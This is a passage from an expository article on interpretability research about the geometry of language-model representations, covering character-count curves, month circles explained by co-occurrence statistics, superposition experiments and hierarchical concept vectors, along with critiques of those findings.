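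The explanation of the last step is also incomplete. A flat boundary works when there is one likely next word of known length, but often several words of different lengths are plausible, or the next word consists of several tokens. The model could in principle give the newline the probability of every word that is too long to fit. The team tested this by comparing Haiku's predictions at the end of a line with its predictions for the same text without newlines. The two distributions were quite different, so the model doesn't seem to work that way.

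### The curve in open models

Only Anthropic has access to Claude 3.5 Haiku's activations, so outside researchers have looked for the curve in open models. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) took 1,000 web documents, wrapped them at 150 characters, and tested models from five families. The table shows how often the models predicted a newline where one was due, and how well a linear probe could predict the character count from the best layer. Where T-Tech reports accuracy only for a family, the table gives the range.

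| Model | Newline accuracy | Best probe R² | Layer | Variance in first three components |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 78% | 0.87 | 11 | 94% |
| Qwen3-8B | 63% | 0.85 | 5 | 95% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | not given | 0.79 | 5 | 97% |
| Pythia-160m | 36% | 0.74 | 3 | 95% |
| Pythia-410m | 64% | 0.72 | 6 | 97% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 64–75% (family) | 0.49 | 18 | 98% |
| GPT-2 | 12–20% (family) | 0.36 | 6 | 79% |

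Most of these models have a smooth curve ordered by character count. Size doesn't determine whether a model can do the task, since Pythia-410m does far better than the largest GPT-2. T-Tech suspects that the training data matter more. Probe scores don't reliably show how well a model does the task. The two Pythia models have about the same probe score, but one predicts newlines almost twice as often as the other, and Gemma-3-4B has a low probe score although every model in its family does well at the task.

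These models differ from Haiku in three main ways. The count is easiest to read in layer 3 or later, while in Haiku it is already clear after layer 1. Three components are usually enough, while Haiku needed six. The best probes also make larger errors than Haiku's. Sparse autoencoders for Llama and Gemma-2 do contain features that peak at particular counts, and in both models the selected features rebuild the curve well.

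T-Tech's results are correlations, and they come from a single line width. When every line has about 150 characters, the number of characters so far and the number remaining always add up to about 150, so probing can't show which of them the model represents. Gurnee and colleagues avoided this by varying the width. The single width also makes it harder to interpret T-Tech's finding that the curve in the stronger models makes one full turn in about 155 characters. This is close to the line width, so it may reflect the range of counts that T-Tech measured and not a period built into the models. Repeating the measurement with 80-character lines would help to decide between these explanations.

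In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) intervened on the curve in Llama-3.1-8B. They wrapped documents at widths up to 300 and measured how many characters too early the model first predicted a newline. At a width of 150, the average error was 7.6 characters. Removing the three main components of the curve at layer 5 raised it to 22.5, while removing three random directions made no difference. So this model also uses the count, or at least something that lies in those three directions.

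They then trained three probes to read the count as a position on an ideal helix, with a sine and a cosine for the turn and a third coordinate for the height. Removing the probes' directions had little effect on lines of up to 150 characters. Training a probe finds the directions that best predict the count, but later layers may read the count from other directions. Yudin found something similar with the circles in month arithmetic, where removing the probe directions did little harm.

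Todd and colleagues mainly wanted to find out whether correcting a model's geometry can improve the model. They trained a small set of additional weights in the first six layers to move the layer 5 activations closer to the ideal helix, without using the correct line breaks in training. Averaged over all widths, the error fell from 13.5 to 7.3 characters. Ordinary training on the correct line breaks reduced it to 4.6.

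The comparisons weaken this apparent support for the helix. Training the activations so that a linear probe gives the right count, without a helix, brought the error down to 7.9. Even a helix in three random dimensions brought it down to 10.6, almost half of the improvement. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from making the count clearer, whatever its shape. Shape mattered more for month arithmetic, where training toward ideal circles raised accuracy from 36 to 73 percent, compared with 61 percent for evenly spaced points on a line. The helix training also lowered the model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 65.4 to 62.5 percent.

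Copying the improved helix coordinates into the original model reduced the error only from 13.5 to 12.9. To recover two thirds of the improvement at that layer, Todd and colleagues had to copy 1,024 of the 4,096 dimensions. The helix is therefore a useful target for training, but three coordinates don't capture what the training changed. The helix also accounts for 69 percent of the variance between 20 and 150 characters, the range on which they fitted it, but only 18 percent when the range extends to 300.

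None of this shows that Llama-3.1-8B rotates one curve against another as Haiku does. Bassi and Tomar (2026), in *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, looked for such rotations in Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-4B, using four other quantities: the nesting depth of brackets, the indentation of Python code, positions in tables, and the size of numbers. Their measure is one minus the correlation between the distances among the mean vectors before and after a head's query map, so a head that preserves the arrangement scores zero. For indentation, the highest score was 0.80 in Qwen, compared with 0.21 and 0.33 in the Gemma models. Qwen's heads kept the indentation levels in order. They rearranged the sizes of numbers almost as strongly but did not preserve their order, so a high score alone does not indicate a useful computation.

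The mean vectors for bracket depth and table columns lie almost along one dimension in all three models, which Bassi and Tomar take as a partial confirmation of the pattern in Haiku. The bracket result is doubtful. In Gemma-2-2B, depth 0 has its own direction, while depths 2 to 10 are nearly identical. One point far from a tight cluster puts most of the variance along one dimension even if the model doesn't represent depth as a scale. The probes for bracket depth also got 99 percent of the training examples right but only 53 to 57 percent of new ones. Bassi and Tomar acknowledge the poor probe scores and the risk of inferring a shape from averages. Their interventions test whether a probe can still read a quantity, not whether the model uses it.

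### Countdown heads in a larger model

Nobody appears to have shown a comparable mechanism in a 2026 frontier model. The closest case is in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, which Meta released in 2024, the same year as Claude 3.5 Haiku. In *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026) asked the model for sentences with a set length and last word, such as a ten-word sentence ending in "telescope". For lengths up to ten words, nearly all its sentences were exactly the right length.

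They patched activations between prompts with different target lengths and found that the model last reads the target in layer 18. Three attention heads in that layer produce large outputs when they attend to the target. One is most active early in the sentence, another in the middle and the third at the end, and their ranges overlap like those of Haiku's boundary heads.

The same heads work when the prompt doesn't state a length. Dunefsky and colleagues gave the model strings of random characters of equal length and found that it stores their length at the mark that closes each string, much as Haiku stores the line width at the newline. When they replaced the activations at the closing marks with ones from shorter strings, the model ended the next string at about the shorter length.

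Dunefsky and colleagues then compared the heads' keys, which carry the length of the earlier strings, with the queries, which carry the position in the current string. For lengths from 5 to 49 characters, the keys and queries lie on similar rippled curves. In two of the three heads, the query for each position is most similar to the key for the same length, and in the third the match is somewhat skewed. They conclude that the geometry is the same as in Haiku. Two of them had worked on the Haiku study, so this isn't an independent replication. The patching shows that the stored length matters, but the evidence that the curves align comes from plots and similarities.

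The researchers built probes from these heads' outputs and ran them on ordinary text and chat logs to find out where else the model uses the heads. The probes responded near the ends of DNA sequences, cells in text tables, SHA-256 hashes (which always have 64 characters) and tweets quoted in news articles. They also responded in haikus, most strongly at the end of the second line.

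## Why related words form circles and curves

Language models represent months on a circle and character counts on a rippled curve, and similar shapes appear in models of different sizes from different companies. These shapes may just reflect word statistics in the training text, where January appears near February more often than near August. Or models may form them because they are useful, as when Claude 3.5 Haiku rotates one counting curve onto another to find the end of a line. If the shapes come from word statistics, a short description of those statistics would also describe much of a model's geometry, including any parts the model never uses in its computations.

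### A circle from counting words

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, worked out the statistical explanation for word embeddings. These are older and simpler models, such as word2vec, that give each word one fixed vector whatever the sentence. They learn only from how often pairs of words appear near each other. If P_ij is the probability of finding words i and j together, and P_i and P_j are their separate probabilities, the vectors depend on a table with the entries

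M_ij = (P_ij − P_i P_j) / ½(P_ij + P_i P_j).

An entry is zero if two words occur together as often as they would by chance, and positive if they occur together more often. It is 0.67 if they occur together twice as often as they would by chance.

Earlier work by some of the same researchers showed that training such a model roughly amounts to finding the table's eigenvectors. An eigenvector is a list of numbers that only gets rescaled when the table multiplies it, and the eigenvalue is the scaling factor. Each eigenvector gives every word one coordinate, scaled by the square root of the eigenvalue's absolute value. If the word vectors have enough dimensions, one can analyze the twelve months separately from the other words.

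Now suppose that the entry for two months depends only on the interval between them, so that April and June have the same entry as November and January. Each row of the months' table is then the row above it, shifted by one place. Mathematicians call such a table circulant, and its eigenvectors are always sines and cosines. To see why, write c(d) for the entry of two months d apart, and multiply row i by a cosine wave that goes through n cycles a year:

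Σ c(d) cos(2πn(i + d)/12) = λₙ cos(2πni/12), where λₙ = Σ c(d) cos(2πnd/12).

Expanding the left-hand side also gives sine terms, but they cancel because c(d) is the same d months ahead and d months back. So the table only rescales the wave. The matching sine wave has the same eigenvalue, and the waves therefore come in pairs. With θ = 2πi/12, month i sits at

(a₁ cos θ, a₁ sin θ, a₂ cos 2θ, a₂ sin 2θ, a₃ cos 3θ, …), up to a common scale.

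The first two coordinates trace a circle in calendar order. The next two go round twice a year, the two after that three times, and so on. In three dimensions the circle bends up and down twice, like the rim of a potato crisp.

### One parameter for the whole curve

The sizes a₁, a₂ and so on depend on how quickly the association between months fades with the interval. Karkada and colleagues counted pairs of words up to 16 words apart in English Wikipedia, and found that it fades roughly exponentially. They measure time so that the year runs from −1 to 1, and describe the fading as exp(−|Δx|/σ), where Δx is the interval and σ sets the speed. They add up the contributions from different years, since "January" near "April" may mean the January before or the one after. For a large number of evenly spaced points, this gives

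aₙ = √(2σ/(1 + σ²kₙ²)), with kₙ = πn.

A pair's share of the variance is proportional to aₙ². Take σ = 1, which means that the association falls by a factor of about 2.7 over half a year. Then a₁² = 2/(1 + π²) = 0.184 and a₂² = 2/(1 + 4π²) = 0.049, while the sum over all pairs is 0.313. The first pair therefore carries about 59 percent of the variance, and the first two about 75 percent. (With exactly twelve points, the figures are 61 and 78 percent.) If the association faded much faster, a flat plot would show far less of the curve:

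| Cycles per year | Share of variance, σ = 1 | Share of variance, σ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59% | 20% |
| 2 | 16% | 16% |
| 3 | 7% | 12% |
| 4 | 4% | 9% |
| 5 or more | 14% | 43% |

σ determines all the proportions of the curve. If σ = 1, for example, the second pair has 52 percent of the first pair's amplitude. Karkada and colleagues estimated σ from the word counts and compared the predicted curve with real embeddings, without adjusting the curve to fit them. It matched well for months. It also matched for the 365 dates of the year when they treated phrases such as "January 1" as single words. The months formed a similar circle in Gemma 2 2B, a modern language model.

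The fit is a little less economical than it sounds. The formula predicts the waves' relative sizes fairly well but usually gets their overall scale wrong, because the real table has many negative eigenvalues that the simple theory leaves out. The exponential also doesn't fit the entries for a month paired with itself. "May" falls off the circle in word embeddings because it is also a verb, so the researchers excluded it when they computed the components.

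### Years have ends

Calendar months wrap around, but a range of years has a beginning and an end, so its table isn't circulant. Karkada and colleagues solved this case too. The coordinates are still waves, but they no longer come in equal pairs, and their frequencies aren't whole numbers. With σ = 1, the first coordinate completes about 0.65 of a cycle between the first year and the last. The second completes about 1.05 cycles, with roughly two thirds of the first one's amplitude. Plotted against each other, they form an open curve like a horseshoe, and the faster waves add ripples.

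The embeddings of the years from 1700 to 2020 follow these curves, apart from kinks at the two world wars. Wikipedia has so many articles about the wars that those years don't co-occur with others in the usual way. Gemma splits a year into digits, so its representations of 1735 and 1835 are more similar than the theory predicts. The theory also extends loosely to maps. If the association between US states depended only on the distance between them, the largest components would vary slowly across the country, as they do in the embeddings. In Gemma, the largest component mostly distinguished states with two-token names, such as West Virginia, so the researchers had to set it aside.

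The waves also explain how a linear probe can recover a year from a curve. A straight line is a sum of waves, so the more waves a probe can use, the more closely it can approximate the line. For a closed scale, Karkada and colleagues prove that the squared error falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of components. The linear probe for Haiku's character count may score highly for the same reason.

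### Ripples from too few dimensions

Gurnee and colleagues derived the same waves without using word counts. They asked how to place 150 points around a circle so that each is similar to its near neighbours and perpendicular to all the others. This is easy in 150 dimensions, and the table of similarities is again circulant. The best approximation in fewer dimensions keeps only the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues, which here are the slowest waves.

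Suppose one keeps five: a constant and the first two pairs. If each point was similar only to its very closest neighbours, these five have almost equal eigenvalues, and the similarity of two points an angle θ apart becomes

(1 + 2 cos θ + 2 cos 2θ) / 5.

The similarity starts at 1, drops to zero at 72 degrees, and reaches −0.25 at about 104 degrees. It returns to zero at 144 degrees and rises to 0.2 on the opposite side of the circle. So points that should be unrelated alternate between negative and positive similarity. Engineers call this ringing. It happens because the approximation leaves out the fast waves needed to make a narrow peak and cancel everything outside it.

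Each added dimension makes the peak narrower. With five dimensions, a point has positive similarity to the 29 nearest points on either side, and with eleven, only to the nearest 13. A model therefore trades capacity for resolution, since it needs more dimensions to tell neighbouring values apart. For a given number of dimensions, the rippled curve comes closest to the desired pattern of similarities. In a simulation, Gurnee and colleagues confined 100 points to a sphere in six dimensions and let each attract its six nearest neighbours on either side and repel the rest. The points also settled into a rippled curve. In Haiku, the ripples get stronger over the first few layers as the estimate of the count becomes more precise.

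Both derivations begin with a circulant table and keep its slowest waves, so finding ripples in a model doesn't show which explanation is right. Karkada and colleagues measured their table in text, while Gurnee and colleagues assumed a pattern that would help a model tell values apart. Gurnee and colleagues' account suits the character count better, because Karkada and colleagues' theory is about words that appear near each other, and a count such as "42 characters so far" isn't a word. Karkada and colleagues still cite Haiku's curve as an example of what they want to explain.

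### Removing the months from each other's company

The circle of months does not come only from months appearing near other months. Karkada and colleagues tested this by setting every entry for a pair of months in the co-occurrence table to the value for unrelated words. They describe the test as removing all sentences in which two months co-occur, but those sentences still counted towards the entries that link months to other words. From the edited table, they computed embeddings with 1,000 dimensions for a vocabulary of 25,000 words. The months still formed a circle in the right order, and the similarities between them were close to those in the original table.

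The explanation is that many other words have a season. "Ski" appears more often near "December" than near "August", while "beach" does the opposite. Karkada and colleagues model this with a hidden variable t, the time of year. Word i has a favourite time tᵢ, and its probability at time t is

P(i | t) = P(i)(1 + g(t − tᵢ)),

where g is highest at zero and falls off on both sides. If words occur independently once the season is fixed, averaging over the year gives a probability for each pair that depends only on the gap between their favourite times. So the table for all seasonal words is circulant, not just the part for the months. Its largest eigenvalues grow in proportion to the number of seasonal words. The edit changed only 144 of the table's 625 million entries, too few to disturb the main seasonal waves. With 1,000 dimensions the embeddings can't reproduce every entry anyway, so they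 keep the large patterns, and these put the months back in order.

In a further test that supports this, the researchers made a small table from the twelve months and ten strongly seasonal words, again without any direct association between months, and recovered the order of the months. Replacing the seasonal words with the number words "one" to "seventeen" didn't work. Adding more words improved the reconstruction, and seasonal words improved it faster than random ones.

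The circle of months is a more useful compression than it would be if it described only the twelve months, because the same seasonal coordinate also helps to place words like "ski", "beach" and "hurricane". A list with a separate feature for each month would leave out this connection.

### What distance along the curve measures

A circle in the right order could still have unequal steps. Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, asked when distance along a curve has a meaning. They assume that for nearby values, cosine similarity depends only on how far apart the values are:

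cos = g(d²), with g decreasing at zero.

The squared distance between two vectors of length one is 2 minus twice their cosine similarity. When d is small, the distance between the vectors is therefore about √(−2g′(0)) · d, where g′(0) is the slope of g at zero. Adding up many small steps gives the theorem that the length of any path along the manifold is proportional to the length of the matching path through the concept. The theorem requires no other information about g. Path length still measures how far apart two distant points are, even when their similarity is a poor guide to it.

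The researchers tested this by linking each point to its nearest neighbours and adding up the steps along the path between two points. For the dates of the year in an OpenAI text-embedding model, path length correlated at 0.97 with the number of days between dates. Colours in the same model fitted a colour wheel only weakly. The years of the twentieth century in GPT-2 were in almost perfect order, but recent years were too far apart. The fit improved to 0.99 when the researchers replaced each year with log(2019 − year), using 2019 because GPT-2 was released that year. On that scale, the step from 1998 to 1999 is almost six times as long as the step from 1900 to 1901.

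Modell and colleagues chose the logarithm after the plain scale had failed, so the 0.99 is more a description than a prediction. They also had to project the text embeddings into a few dimensions first, and warn that a single wrong link between neighbours can ruin the estimates. Still, the stretched years are a problem for a theory in which association depends only on the interval between years, because every one-year step would then have the same length. Haiku's character counts also depart from symmetry, since its features cover wider ranges as the count grows. The waves are a good first approximation in both cases, but a full description has to include the stretching.

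(The two theories also disagree about very short distances. With an exponential decay, the distance between two points is proportional to the square root of the interval, so the predicted curve gets longer and longer as one adds points in between. Keeping only the slow waves makes it smooth again.)

### Sharing space with words that belong together

Word embeddings do not necessarily behave like a network that packs features into superposition. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) studied the month circle in such a network. They listed which of 10,000 common words occurred in each passage of Wikipedia text, then trained a small network to compress each list into fewer dimensions and reconstruct it. *Toy Models of Superposition* used the same design, but its features were mostly uncorrelated, so interference was only noise.

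With real text, interference can help. "Christmas" is more likely to appear when "December" does, so a network can place the two in similar directions and use the presence of one to help reconstruct the other. Prieto and colleagues found that with 1,000 dimensions the months formed a circle, with "Christmas" and "summer" near the months they go with. In an extreme case, the network could hardly reconstruct "Beatles" when it was the only word present, but did much better in real passages, where related words such as the band members' names helped.

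The circle depended on the network having few dimensions. In a simpler experiment with twelve features correlated in a ring, the network arranged them in a circle when it had fewer than six dimensions. With six to ten dimensions it used pairs of opposite directions, and with twelve it gave each feature its own direction. In the text experiment, the months also moved towards separate directions as the researchers added dimensions, but Roman numerals kept their ordered arrangement for longer. A penalty on large weights, which is common when training language models, favours the correlated arrangements because they need smaller weights.

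This limits how far one can generalise from word embeddings. Their training target is the table of associations between words, so adding dimensions reproduces the circle more exactly. Prieto and colleagues' network has to identify individual words, and with enough dimensions it does so without a circle. A language model also has to predict particular words, so its training data can favour a circle without guaranteeing one.

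### Circles that don't come from correlations

Prieto and colleagues also trained networks on tasks with uncorrelated inputs. One network learned modular addition, and another learned to predict the direction from one US city to another without being given their coordinates. Each pair of inputs appeared only once in the data, so no two numbers or cities appeared together more often than any other two. The networks' representations of numbers still formed circles, and their representations of cities formed a map. Linear probes could locate cities they hadn't seen in training on this map with an R² of 0.98.

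These networks depended on the shapes. The table shows their accuracy when the researchers kept only the directions for the coordinates or circles, and when they removed only those directions.

| Task | Whole representation | Only the shape's directions | Without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directions between cities | 98% | 93% | 22% |
| Modular addition | 100% | 94% | 3% |

Prieto and colleagues suggest checking whether an arrangement matches the correlations in the data. If it doesn't, the task must have produced it. The check is less useful for the circle of months in a language model, because the data contains those correlations whether or not the model also computes with the circle. Prieto and colleagues leave separating the effects of correlations and task in large models to later work.

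Language models also use context to modify the representations they learn from word statistics. When Karkada and colleagues gave Gemma the single word "May", the word's vector stayed off the circle in every layer. In the sentence "The month of the year is May", the vector moved towards its proper place on the circle through successive layers. A theory of fixed word vectors can predict where "May" belongs among the other months, but it doesn't explain how the model determines which meaning applies.

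The law greatly compresses the description of the positions. Listing them takes up to eleven coordinates for each of the twelve months, or 132 numbers, and more than 130,000 numbers for the 365 dates. The law generates all of these from σ and an overall scale, to the accuracy of the fit. Researchers still have to measure the directions in which a particular model stores these coordinates. They also can't derive the model's calculations from σ. GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B both have a circle of months, but GPT-2 fails at calendar sums, while Llama-3.1-8B solves them by base-10 addition. Karkada and colleagues therefore treat the origin of the shapes and their use as two closely related research programmes.

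Modell and colleagues give a reason for later layers to use the bends. If the years lie on a straight line, any weighted sum that a layer takes of its input can only rise or only fall as the year increases. If they lie on a curve that bends through several dimensions, a weighted sum can also peak in the 1960s and be low before and after. The shape of the curve therefore determines which functions of the year the next layer can compute in one step.

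Modell (2026), in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, looked for such functions in Llama 2-7b, using the release dates of almost 30,000 songs, films and books. His method learns which functions of the date a linear probe can predict, and builds the curve from them. The function that the probe predicted best was nearly the year, and others together distinguished the decades from the 1950s to the 2010s. He then took vectors from the curve, added them to the activation at the last token of a title, and measured how often the model gave a release date within two years of the target.

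The steering shifted the model's answers towards the target years. It worked best at layer 8 or 14, depending on the age of the work, became much weaker after layer 15, and had no effect from layer 20 on. The model has probably copied the date to later tokens by then. So the later layers use something that lies along this curve. But Modell enlarged the vectors a hundredfold and didn't compare them with steps along a straight line, so the experiment doesn't show that the later layers depend on the curve's bends.

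## Categories and hierarchies as polytopes and orthogonal steps

Days, years and character counts have an order that a curve can follow. Categories such as mammals, birds, reptiles and fish instead belong to a hierarchy, in which all four are kinds of animal and mammals include dogs and elephants. In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2024) worked out what geometry a hierarchy should have and looked for it in two models.

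### From a direction to a vector with a length

Park and colleagues study only the last step of a language model. After the final layer, the model has a vector λ(x) for the text x so far. It also has a fixed vector γ(y) for each token y in its vocabulary, known as the token's unembedding vector. The dot product of the two is the token's logit, so

P(y | x) is proportional to exp(λ(x) · γ(y)).

One could stretch all the token vectors in some direction and shrink the text vectors to match, and no probability would change. Whether two token vectors are perpendicular therefore depends on an arbitrary choice of coordinates. To remove the arbitrariness, Park and colleagues use what they call a causal inner product. Two concepts are causally separable if one can vary each freely without the other, like the language of a word and the sex of the person it describes. A causal inner product is a dot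 product under which such concepts are perpendicular. In practice they estimate it by whitening the token vectors:

g(y) = Cov(γ)^(−1/2) (γ(y) − the average of γ).

After whitening, the token vectors spread equally in every direction. The text vector gets the inverse transformation and becomes ℓ(x), so all probabilities stay the same.

Under this definition, a vector represents "is an animal" if adding it to ℓ(x), for any text x, makes animal words more likely. The addition must also not affect any concept that is causally separable from "animal" or subordinate to it, where a concept is subordinate if all its words are animal words. So the vector may not make "dog" more likely relative to "cat".

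This requirement gives the vector a length. Adding ℓ_animal changes the log odds of "dog" against "cat" by ℓ_animal · (g(dog) − g(cat)). If that has to be zero, every animal word must have the same dot product with ℓ_animal. By the same argument all other words share a single value, which a suitable choice of origin sets to zero. Park and colleagues then choose the length so that

ℓ_animal · g(y) = ‖ℓ_animal‖² if y is an animal word, and 0 if it isn't.

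The vectors for concepts such as "mammal" and "bird" have a length as well as a direction, so they can be added and subtracted. Without lengths, their sum would not be definite. A category becomes a polytope, a solid with flat sides, whose corners are the vectors of its members. The category {mammal, bird, reptile, fish} has four members, so its polytope is a tetrahedron.

### Animal, mammal, dog

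The orthogonality follows quickly if one assumes, for simplicity, that the mammal vector is an average of mammal words. Every mammal word is also an animal word, so each has the dot product ‖ℓ_animal‖² with the animal vector. Their average has it too, and therefore

ℓ_animal · (ℓ_mammal − ℓ_animal) = 0.

The paper's proof, which doesn't need averages, shows that ℓ_mammal − ℓ_animal represents the contrast between mammals and other animals. That contrast is subordinate to "animal", so adding ℓ_animal must not affect it. This makes ℓ_mammal − ℓ_animal perpendicular to ℓ_animal under the causal inner product. Similar arguments show that the step from animal to mammal is perpendicular to the step from mammal to dog, and that the step from plant to animal is perpendicular to the step from mammal to bird.

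One can therefore write "dog" as a sum of perpendicular steps:

ℓ_dog = ℓ_animal + (ℓ_mammal − ℓ_animal) + (ℓ_dog − ℓ_mammal).

Suppose, to have easy numbers, that the three parts have lengths 3, 4 and 12. Pythagoras' theorem gives the lengths of the whole vectors.

| Concept | Animal part | Step to mammal | Step to dog | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Mammal | 3 | 4 | 0 | 5 |
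| Dog | 3 | 4 | 12 | 13 |

The more specific a concept is, the longer its vector. The cosine similarity is 3/5 between "animal" and "mammal" and 3/13 between "animal" and "dog". "Bird" has the same animal part as "mammal" but adds its own step. If that step is also 4 long and perpendicular to the mammal step, "bird" and "mammal" have a similarity of 9/25. But the orthogonality relations don't fix the angle between these two steps, which could point far enough away from each other to cancel the shared part's contribution to the similarity.

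### The test on WordNet

Park and colleagues tested the theory on LLaMA-3-8B and on Gemma-2B, which has a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens and a 2,048-dimensional representation. They took the hierarchy from WordNet, a database that arranges English words from general to specific. They kept the 593 noun concepts and 364 verb concepts that have at least 50 words in Gemma's vocabulary.

The researchers estimated a vector for each concept from 70 percent of its words, using a variant of linear discriminant analysis that looks for a direction along which those words all lie at about the same distance from zero. They then projected the held-out words onto the vector and divided by its squared length. The theory predicts 1 for words that belong to the concept and 0 for others. In Gemma, the averages were close to these values for most noun and verb concepts. When the researchers shuffled the token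 vectors among the words, the held-out words scored about 0. The step from each parent to its child was also nearly perpendicular to the parent, though only after whitening. Results for the nouns were much the same in LLaMA-3-8B.

The researchers also added vectors to the text representation and measured how the log odds changed for two contrasts. The log odds should change for the first contrast and stay the same for the second, which is subordinate to it.

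| Vector added | Change in that contrast | Subordinate contrast | Its change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant to animal | 5.13 | Mammal to reptile | −0.06 |
| Fluid to solid | 9.83 | Crystal to food | 0.38 |
| Scientist to contestant | 14.42 | Athlete to player | −0.15 |

A change of 5.13 multiplies the odds by about 170. The changes averaged in the last column have standard deviations between 1.1 and 1.5, so the odds for a typical pair of one mammal word and one reptile word still change by a factor of about three.

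This is weaker causal evidence than it appears, because the vector is added after the last layer. As Park and colleagues point out, the change therefore always equals ℓ · (g(y₁) − g(y₀)), whatever the text. The experiment measures the arrangement of the token vectors again, and doesn't show whether the layers before them ever produce "animal" as a separate contribution. Park and colleagues also used all the words of each concept for the added vectors, with none held out.

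### What a simplex saves

A simplex is a triangle, a tetrahedron, or the equivalent shape in another dimension, with no corner lying in the flat space through the others. Park and colleagues prove that a category forms a simplex if the model can set the probabilities of its members freely. If three members lie on a line, any push along the line that favors the third also changes the odds between the first two. In a triangle, a push toward one corner at right angles to the opposite side leaves the odds between the other two members unchanged.

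A simplex with k corners needs k − 1 dimensions, one fewer than k separate directions, whether the category has four members or 593. This difference disappears if the part the members share is also counted. Mammals, birds, reptiles and fish need three dimensions for their differences and one for "animal", the same total as four separate directions.

Nesting categories in a hierarchy doesn't reduce the number of dimensions either; it only reorganizes them. With four classes of animal and five species in each, telling the classes apart takes three dimensions, and telling the species apart takes four more within each class, for a total of 3 + 4 × 4 = 19. A single simplex with 20 corners, one per species, also needs 19. The two totals are equal for every tree.

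A flat circle of months needs only two dimensions because neighboring months overlap, as neighboring days do on the weekday circle. A push towards April therefore also raises March and May. This overlap is acceptable for months, since March or May is often among a model's other candidates when it is uncertain about April. But there is no similar general reason for a push towards "whale" to raise one particular bird.

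The number of dimensions can fall much further when attributes are causally separable. Suppose each of the 20 species can be male or female, and young or adult. A simplex for the 80 combinations needs 79 dimensions, but 21 are enough if all species share one direction for sex and one for age. However, these attributes apply across species and are not part of the hierarchy.

The hierarchy does shorten other parts of the description. One vector raises the logits of all animal words by the same amount, so a layer can add that vector to make an animal word more likely without favoring a particular animal. A rule that lists an adjustment for each animal word would be far longer. The hierarchy might also shorten the table of similarities, which covers 175,528 pairs for 593 concepts. If all the steps were perpendicular, including those to siblings such as mammal and bird, the dot product of any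 two concepts would be the squared length of their closest shared ancestor. The tree and 593 lengths would then replace the table. Park and colleagues show in heatmaps that the similarities follow the tree, but they don't say how much of the variation such a rule would capture.

They also suggest a change to sparse autoencoders. The vectors for "animal", "mammal" and "bird" overlap strongly, so a dictionary may have trouble separating them. Entries for "animal", "mammal minus animal" and "bird minus animal" would be as easy to interpret and would overlap less.

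### Bleggs, rubes and other nonsense

Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues argue in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a LessWrong post, that these results would appear almost anywhere. They ran the original code on words for emotions and on five nonsense categories, each a list of about a hundred unrelated objects. They also replaced Gemma's unembedding vectors with random ones. In each case they got pictures much like the originals, with perpendicular vectors and simplices.

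They attribute this to the large number of dimensions. Two random vectors in n dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 1/√n in size, which is 0.022 for Gemma's 2,048 dimensions, and whitening brings the token vectors even closer to perpendicular. A random point also almost never falls inside a polytope with a few corners elsewhere in the space.

The objection to the simplices is correct, because any three points form a triangle unless they lie on a line, and any four in a high-dimensional space will almost certainly form a tetrahedron. Park, who replied in the comments, doesn't dispute this. He says the contribution is the definition of length and the prediction that a category's words should cluster at the corners, and he grants that in practice they are slightly dispersed.

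Golechha and colleagues illustrate the orthogonality test with six tokens, a to f, whose vectors are perpendicular and one unit long. They call a, b and c "bleggs" and the others "rubes", and they also call one of the bleggs, a, a "lant". By Park and colleagues' rule for lengths, the blegg vector is the average (a + b + c)/3. Its dot product with the lant vector, a, is 1/3, which is also its squared length, so the step from blegg to lant is perpendicular to blegg. (Their post uses the sum a + b + c instead of the average, and the step is then not perpendicular.) Every hierarchy one could invent for these tokens passes the orthogonality test.

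But the steps are perpendicular to their parents because every lant is a blegg. Having vectors that are nearly perpendicular to everything else would not be enough. If two unrelated concepts have perpendicular vectors p and c of equal length, the step c − p has a cosine similarity of −0.71 with p. So if Gemma's vectors were merely close to perpendicular, the steps would have clearly negative cosines with their parents. A revised version of Park and colleagues' paper, written partly in response to the criticism, tests this with randomly chosen parents and finds cosines far from zero.

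The revision also confirms that set inclusion alone can produce orthogonal steps. After the token vectors are shuffled, they no longer reflect meaning, but the words of "mammal" are still a subset of the words of "animal", and the steps were still orthogonal. Orthogonality in the original test was therefore not evidence that the model represents the hierarchy.

To get around this, Park and colleagues drew 70 percent of the words for each concept independently, so that the words used for "mammal" were no longer a subset of those used for "animal". The cosines fell to around −0.2 with shuffled vectors but stayed near zero with the real ones. Averages of random vectors should give about −0.2, since their cosine works out to −0.24 if the parent has twice as many words as the child and −0.16 if it has four times as many.

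This control is convincing evidence for the categories, because different samples of animal words lead to nearly the same vector and random lists don't. It is weaker evidence that orthogonality is a separate finding. The researchers estimate the animal vector by looking for a direction along which animal words, mammals and non-mammals alike, don't differ from one another. Some of the orthogonality may therefore come from how they fit the vectors. They report that the words' projections scatter more with plain averages, but not whether the steps stay perpendicular.

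The emotions example was partly a misunderstanding. Golechha and colleagues had plotted the joy words in a plane defined by "sadness" and "emotion", and took the plot as a sign that joy and sadness are perpendicular, although they are opposites. Park points out that they never estimated a vector for joy. When he estimated one from their word lists, joy and sadness had a cosine similarity of 0.22, ten times the typical value for random vectors. Opposites can have a positive similarity because both are emotions, and related categories should share the part that belongs to their parent. The step between joy and sadness had a cosine of 0.68 with sadness, which is far from perpendicular. The theory doesn't predict that they should be perpendicular, because joy is not a kind of sadness.

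Similarity between siblings (concepts with the same parent) may be a better test than the orthogonal steps, which an invented hierarchy can also reproduce. Siblings are clearly similar in the real token vectors but almost perpendicular in the shuffled ones, even though the relation between parent and child survives the shuffling.

### Hierarchies inside the network

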